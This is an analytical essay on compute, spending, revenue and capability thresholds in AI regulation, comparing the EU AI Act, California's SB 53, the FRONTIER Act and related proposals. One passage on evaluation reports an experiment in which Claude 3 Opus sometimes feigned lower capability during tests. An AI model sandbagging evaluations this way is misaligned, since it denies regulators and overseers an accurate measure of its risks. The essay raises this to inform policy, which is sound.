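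Supporters add that a compute threshold spares most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which followed the veto of SB 1047, argues that if every new model had to be tested for dangerous capabilities instead, developers would run thousands of tests on models that obviously posed no threat, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. Casper and colleagues argue more narrowly, in their paper on evidence-based policy, that cost and compute may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can test AI systems well.

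The argument that the thresholds spare the industry will weaken as more models cross them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. These models will come from a smaller number of developers, since the largest train several each.

### Whether money and user numbers do worse

Transformer claims that spending on a model and its number of users are even less closely related to performance than training compute is. The article gives no data for this, and Heim and Koessler don't rate spending at all. The cost figures in earlier sections only partly support the claim about spending.

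Spending on a final training run is compute multiplied by the price the developer paid for each operation. If that price is unrelated to how capable the model is, then:

share explained by spending = share explained by compute × V / (V + P)

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains about 32 per cent of the variation in capability across models. Suppose that models typically differ from the average by a factor of ten in compute and a factor of two in the price per unit of compute. Spending would then explain about 29 per cent, almost as much as compute. But if models typically differed by only a factor of two in compute, spending would explain half as much as compute does. Compute is clearly better only for comparing models that used similar amounts of it, but those are the models a threshold has to separate.

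Broader measures of spending may track capability better than compute does. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI's research spending and the capability of its models both rose, while the compute used for the final training run probably fell.

Nobody seems to have measured how closely user numbers follow performance, but the link is probably weak. Users arrive after release, and their number depends on price, marketing and whether a company builds the model into a phone or an office program. A powerful model that a developer keeps for its own research has no outside users.

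Regulators use the number of users to measure how many people a failure could affect, so this measure should not be judged by how well it tracks performance. Heim and Koessler think user numbers track the risk of accidents, and to some extent misuse, but not the risk that someone steals a model before release. The EU's Digital Services Act already places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

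### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over a larger or smaller number. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so legislators can't tell whether they have set the threshold at the right level. At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, adds that a focus on future models could divert safety staff from harms that people already face.

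Much of her evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Falcon 180B, for example, has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

These comparisons are less damaging to compute thresholds than they look, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. So although Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, it took about five times as much compute. The smaller training run still produced the better model, which supports Hooker's point. But a fivefold gap is well within the ordinary efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues found, and neither model was close to 10²⁵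 FLOP.

Hooker also notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private training data, and that both problems appear far below the legal thresholds. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is the wrong trigger for regulating such harms. They would handle discrimination through rules on how people use AI, and privacy and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models.

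Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks that thresholds serve as a first filter and misdescribes the laws that use them. They argue that regulators test large models because nobody can predict what those models will do. This addresses the complaint about unpredictability, but not the problem of dangerous models below the threshold.

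Heim and Koessler expected few such models because they thought work after pre-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. That advice became outdated soon afterwards, when OpenAI's o1 made gains from reasoning training, but their broader argument doesn't depend on it.

### Compute used after training

Later critics focus on inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a training threshold could match models above it if a user gives it enough inference compute. A model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. But the paper also reproduces results from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing gains across a 10,000-fold increase.

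According to *Beyond Training*, every existing compute threshold applies to training and none places a duty on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance.

Adding inference compute to training compute would barely change the total, because even a hundred long attempts at a problem take a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run. Counting inference compute across all users would give a much larger number, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. For the total to reflect capability, a regulator would have to weight inference compute by how much it improves the model's answers, which would require testing the model.

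*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for pre-training and adding a lower threshold for some other systems, because any combined total would also depend on how people use the model.

### How the EU combines the two criteria

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

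A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model crosses the threshold or is going to. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk, which Maldonado describes as showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the argument succeeds, the developer can drop the extra tests and precautions.

Models below the threshold can come under the same duties in two ways. A model may have high-impact capabilities according to benchmarks and other technical evidence, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For that decision, Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria that include:

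- the number of parameters
- the amount and quality of training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output
- measured capabilities
- impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, gives the example of a student model that is nearly as capable as its teacher but took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The developer would avoid the presumption but might still fall under the Act because of the student's benchmark results.

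The developer of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to show that the model is less capable than it appears to be. The Commission has to find models below that threshold and gather the evidence itself, usually after release. A law with only a capability test would require that work for every model.

The definition of high-impact capabilities also has a weakness. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" models as those at the frontier at any given moment, so a model can leave the category when newer models overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but about ten points lower than GPT-5.5. Its developer could argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, although it is far more capable than the model that led the field in 2023. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether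 a model can carry one out, regardless of what other models can do.

*Beyond Training* cites Carey, a legal scholar who objects to relying on "systemic risk" at all. Carey argues that the concept is so uncertain that private companies end up making important decisions about what counts as a risk.

### American tests

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by the 10²⁶ figure, whereas the EU's figure only creates a presumption. Developers can easily check whether a model meets a fixed definition, but this one includes weak models above 10²⁶ and excludes highly capable models below it.

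The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and it went to committee on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would override the three states' laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

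The bill's text sets obligations by compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena writes that it would set them according to what a system can do. A frontier model is again one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so reasoning training counts. Read literally, the definition means a small company might also become a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model that already exceeds 10²⁶. The EU, by contrast, has its one-third guideline for modifications.

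Developers that cross the compute threshold fall into three tiers, based on totals for the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish reports on models and report safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits |
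| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. The $50 million revenue threshold is much lower than the $500 million in California's law and covers three years instead of one, so a heavily funded start-up would reach the large tier soon after it began selling its model. A start-up with no sales would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent.

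Mondaq, which publishes briefings by law firms, reports that a June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute figure and instead leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define them. An official can use classified evidence about attacks and act faster than a legislature, but a developer can't tell from the order which models it covers. That uncertainty does little damage in a voluntary scheme, but it would matter much more under the FRONTIER Act, which has penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

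*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that courts and regulators might treat training compute as evidence of risk, even under existing laws that don't mention compute.

Other bills would include capability in the definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds". The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) started from a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but required the Commerce Secretary to base any recommended changes on dangerous capabilities.

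### The case for capability, and its difficulties

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, however its developer built it. Reasoning training, distillation and better data all affect the model's test score, so the regulator doesn't need to decide how to count them. Developers of equally capable models have the same duties, even if one used less compute. If the test measures a specific danger, such as helping to make a biological weapon, it also indicates the potential harm much more directly than a count of operations does.

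The most serious difficulty with capability thresholds is timing, because a model's capabilities can't be measured before it is trained. Forecasts would help, but Heim and Koessler consider them unreliable because forecasters disagree widely. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, and some companies use effective compute to schedule these tests. They might test again each time effective compute has grown by a fixed multiple.

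Effective compute can't easily replace capability as the legal criterion, because its value depends on which test and which estimate of progress the regulator uses. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve sixfold a year, but their range runs from no progress to 50-fold. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods one year newer than the baseline would have 6 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP by the central estimate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, which is on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold.

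Tests also go out of date when the best models all score near 100 per cent, because the scores no longer distinguish between them. That is a serious problem for a law that defines frontier models by comparing models with one another. It matters less for a test of a specific dangerous task, since a model that passes can do the task even if many others can too. The regulator would then need to reconsider whether the task still matters, which it might not if, for example, defenders have adapted.

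Scores depend on how much effort testers put in. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a gain of that size would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to between 63 and 74 per cent. If the legal threshold were 60 per cent, the model would stay below it in a basic test and exceed it in a thorough one, so a developer that runs its own tests would have a reason to choose the basic one.

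A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. In 2024, Järviniemi and Hubinger placed Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in a simulated company and found that during capability evaluations it sometimes pretended to be less capable than it was. The experiment doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it does mean that a low score alone is weak grounds for an exemption.

Independent testing would reduce some of these problems, though testers need the developer's cooperation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research without permission. More than 350 AI researchers signed a letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work. The report also recommends that developers disclose how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they got and who paid them. A regulator would need the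 same information to compare developers' scores.

### A proposal for a capability-based definition

In 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published Maldonado's proposal for a new federal definition of frontier models. Under the proposal, Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to define these models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The agency would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

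Maldonado argues that the current compute thresholds lack a strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A higher threshold would cover fewer models but also exempt more of the efficient ones that concern her.

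The proposal identifies the right agency, since the centre already tests models and can measure particular dangers. But it leaves the hardest choices open, including which tests to use, what score is too high, and who has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it. Maldonado also wants the definition to cover both models at today's technological frontier and models whose capabilities create exceptional risks, without distinguishing between the two groups. An older open model that helps attackers belongs only to the second.

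Consulting industry also creates a conflict of interest. Developers know the most about testing their models, but they would be helping to decide which of those models the law covers. The agency should therefore publish its tests and reasons, except where the details would help attackers.

### Four models under five criteria

Suppose a government wants to find every model that can carry out a cyberattack on a well-defended network with little human help. The four hypothetical models below can all do so. The follower's model came out about six months after the laboratory's. The small firm trained its model partly on 300 billion tokens of answers bought from the laboratory for $3 million. Costs are based on the October 2026 rental price of H100 chips. The last two rows show the share of tasks each model completes in a cyberattack test, first with simple prompts and then with tools and repeated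 attempts.

| | Leading laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Low-cost follower | Small firm's distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Computing cost of training | $580 million | $230 million | $12 million | $0.8 million |
| Company revenue last year | $30 billion | None | $150 million | $5 million |
| Research spending last year | $12 billion | $1.4 billion | $200 million | $10 million |
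| Score in a basic test | 80% | 65% | 58% | 35% |
| Score in a thorough test | 88% | 74% | 67% | 56% |

The next table applies each criterion on its own, with the capability threshold at 50 per cent.

| Criterion | Leading laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Low-cost follower | Small firm's distilled model | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost above $100 million | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Yes |
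| Compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Capability, basic test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed | No |
| Capability, thorough test | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | No |

**Training cost** misses cheap models, and it could catch a weak model simply because its developer paid too much for chips.

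**Compute** thresholds don't depend on the developer's contract, but they miss the same two models, even at the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To catch the distilled model, the threshold would have to be below 4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. Compute thresholds also cause false alarms. If the start-up had used its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP badly and produced a mediocre model, the law would still cover it.

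A revenue threshold results in the most errors here because it also misses the start-up. Used alone, it would also cover every model the laboratory trains, including a small translation model.

**Research spending** catches the start-up before it has any sales. It has the same trouble as revenue with the laboratory's harmless models.

A **capability** threshold identifies all four models, but only with the thorough test and only after training. It can also give a false alarm when the risk depends on access. A tool that finds security flaws might score as highly as the follower's model but be far less dangerous because only a few vetted defenders can use it.

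The EU would presume that the laboratory's and the start-up's models have systemic risk. It could also cover the follower's and the small firm's models through benchmarks or designation, if it noticed them. The FRONTIER Act would put the laboratory in its top tier and the start-up, which has no revenue, in its lowest. It would not cover the follower or the small firm.

A government could combine the criteria by using compute or research spending to impose duties during training, and test results to decide what happens afterwards. That would handle the first two models well, and it would also catch the follower if the regulator tested prominent new models regardless of how much compute they used.

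The small firm's model is the hardest to find, because a regulator can't thoroughly test every model of that size. New York's original clause on distilled models would also have missed it, since the clause applied only above $5 million in computing costs. The laboratory, however, has the small firm's name and a record of the $3 million sale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that current laws and company safety policies contain little about who may obtain a model's capabilities. Requiring the laboratory to check its largest customers might therefore reveal the small firm sooner than any threshold on the firm's own model.

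## Keeping a threshold current

Whichever criterion a legislature chooses, a fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers spend more each year, so more models exceed it, including many that are no longer remarkable. Methods also improve, so models below the threshold become more capable.

A regulator can't correct both problems by moving one number, because they require opposite changes. Suppose the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rise to about 10²⁸ to stay as close to the largest run, but fall to about 5 × 10²³ to keep covering the same capability. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the threshold should cover only the most advanced models or every model with a given dangerous ability.

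### How many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. These are running totals of "notable" models, such as those that set records, attract many citations or have many users.

The projection starts with the largest training run of each year. Epoch AI assumes that spending on hardware for that run grows about threefold a year, that each dollar of hardware delivers 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, and that runs gradually last longer. Together these assumptions imply that the compute used in the largest run will keep growing about 4.6-fold a year, as it has in the past. Epoch AI then estimates how far other models are likely to fall below the largest one from the spread of training compute among models from 2010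 to 2024. Finally, it assumes that the number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year, draws each year's models at random from that spread, and counts those above the threshold.

Two other scenarios change the assumptions about investment and the number of models. The largest computing cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

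| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Models within tenfold of the largest run, in 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

Raising the threshold only temporarily limits how many models a regulator has to cover. In the median scenario, models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after the first ones above 10²⁶, and there are more than 100 models above 10²⁷ by 2030. The number of models above an older threshold, 10²³ FLOP, has already grown this way. Epoch AI counted 11 in 2020 and 81 by 2024.

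The totals could be too low for a regulator's purposes. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, but a law might count them separately. Its database also misses many ordinary models that would exceed a threshold set far below the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them qualified as notable.

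There seems to be no public count of the models that had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2026, so nobody outside the companies can fully check the projection. The little evidence available suggests slower growth. Extending the 4.6-fold trend from Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, gives a largest run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The largest run known by then, Grok 4's, was a tenth of that. Either developers have kept bigger runs secret, or growth has slowed and the conservative scenario is more accurate.

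### Who can change the number

California's SB 53 sets its compute and revenue thresholds in statute, so only the legislature can change them. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators removed that power as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

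The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce use regulations to raise, but not lower, the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the conclusions, and give developers at least 180 days' notice of any change.

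| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Review | Used by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature | Either | Yearly | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Either | When necessary | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | At least every two years | Not yet law |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking more efficient algorithms into account. More efficient algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could treat them only as a reason not to raise it. An administration that disliked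 regulation could raise the thresholds to exempt more developers, while one that worried about cheap models would need Congress to pass another law to lower them.

Two years is also a long time between reviews. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows about 21-fold in that time, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it drops to one thirty-sixth. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect model-based triggers to go out of date quickly and doubt that letting a regulator update them will solve the problem.

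Experience so far offers little guidance. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10²⁶ figure and directed the Commerce Department to update it regularly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted a different figure. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act within a few months of its signing but kept the 10²⁶ figure. A legislature can act fast when the parties have already agreed on the change. It is much less certain that one will do so every year or two, with companies lobbying over each revision.

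### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold needs no such vote, because it changes with the largest training run. A law could, for example, cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. With Grok 4's run as the largest, the threshold in late 2026 would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI uses a different relative rule in its database, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute at its release.

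A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models manageable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest run, while the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP has passed 200 by then.

To apply such a rule, a regulator has to know the size of the largest training run. Outside estimates are too imprecise. Those for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60. Mandatory reports would solve this for developers within the regulator's reach, but they wouldn't cover a Chinese company that sells nothing in the regulator's country, or an unreleased model that falls outside the reporting rules.

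Developers also need to know before training begins whether the threshold will cover them, and they can't see their rivals' plans. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider this when it recommends new definitions. A regulator could address it by announcing a threshold each January, set at a tenth of the largest run reported the year before. Anyone could multiply that figure by ten to find the leader's training compute, so the regulator might have to round it.

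One unusually large run could also distort the threshold. If a single company trained a model with twenty times as much compute as anyone else, the law would no longer cover its competitors, even if some had models that were just as good. A top-five rule avoids this problem, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law covers them, because a company's rank depends on what several others do.

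### Three thresholds over three years

The example below compares a fixed compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fixed training-cost threshold of $100 million, and a relative threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. It makes three assumptions:

- The largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 and grows 4.6-fold a year.
- A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $192 million in late 2026, the price at October's H100 rents, and the price of an operation then falls by a factor of 1.3 each year.
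- The compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year.

The first table converts all three thresholds to FLOP.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 4.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Fixed compute | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Fixed dollars | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Relative | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ |

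The thresholds start within a factor of two of one another, but by 2029 the relative threshold is more than 40 times as high as the other two.

The next table applies them to models from three kinds of developer. The leader does the largest training run each year. The start-up spends $120 million on a new training run every year. The follower uses the best current methods to match the 2026 leader's capability as cheaply as possible.

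| Model | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | All three | All three | All three | All three |
| Start-up | Dollars, relative | Dollars only | Compute, dollars | Compute, dollars |
| Follower | – | Dollars only | None | None |

The start-up's budget stays the same, but cheaper computing takes its training compute past 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028. The relative threshold stops covering the start-up after the first year. By 2029 its model is about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2026 methods, which is roughly 60 times the compute of the largest run known today, but the leader uses about 350 times as much compute as the start-up. A relative threshold therefore has the same weakness as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, since models stop being covered once others overtake them.

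The follower's training costs about $123 million in 2027, $16 million in 2028 and $2 million in 2029. From 2028, none of the three thresholds covers it, so a law that used all three wouldn't cover it either. That result doesn't depend much on the rate of progress. If methods improve only threefold a year, the fixed compute threshold also covers the follower in 2027, but none covers it in 2028. If they improve tenfold a year, none covers it even in 2027.

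The dollar threshold depends more on the assumed prices. If rents rose by as much in 2027 as H100 rents did between January and October 2026, $100 million would buy only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the threshold would become stricter instead of looser.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In October 2026 people in Washington began arguing publicly about how low a compute threshold should be. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas might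 be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued the rules would help established companies, because large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms. The article contrasts the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP it associates with leading models.

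Quartz (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June applied to a model above 10²⁵ FLOP only if its developer also met a company-size test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Sacks's warning would be sound if compute were the only test, because 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $19 million at October prices, which many start-ups could afford.

Anthropic says the draft translates that framework into legislative language. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the size conditions to the framework but doesn't quote equivalent wording from the draft. The answer to Sacks depends on whether the draft keeps the size conditions.

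If it does, most start-ups would be exempt. A company whose final runs cost $19 million would spend roughly $85 million to $200 million a year on research computing, if those runs made up the same share of that spending as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Its spending would have to grow at least fivefold to reach $1 billion. A few start-ups will grow that much, but companies of that size can usually afford testing staff and lawyers.

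The low compute threshold would have more effect on mid-sized and large companies. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue would have duties for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, even one well behind the frontier. Under the example's price assumption, such a model would cost about $9 million to train by 2029. This problem is narrower than the one Sacks described, but it gets worse every year if nobody updates the threshold.

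The hundredfold gap in compute is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kimi K2.5 would probably fall below even a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though it scores about as well as Grok 4. If size conditions protect small firms, legislators have less reason to set a high compute threshold.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks directly on the 10²⁵ figure. TheZvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replying to critics of the draft. The four main criticisms he listed didn't include the compute threshold. A year earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using regulation to harm start-ups. Co-founder Jack Clark replied more generally that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor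 accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in TheZvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including rulemaking power, which he described as "almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill". He saw a possible reason to limit that power, since a president could use it against an AI company he disliked. But if the limit extends to the thresholds, Congress would have to pass a new law whenever 10²⁵ FLOP, $500 million or $1 billion went out of date, which makes Sacks's "eventually" harder to dismiss.
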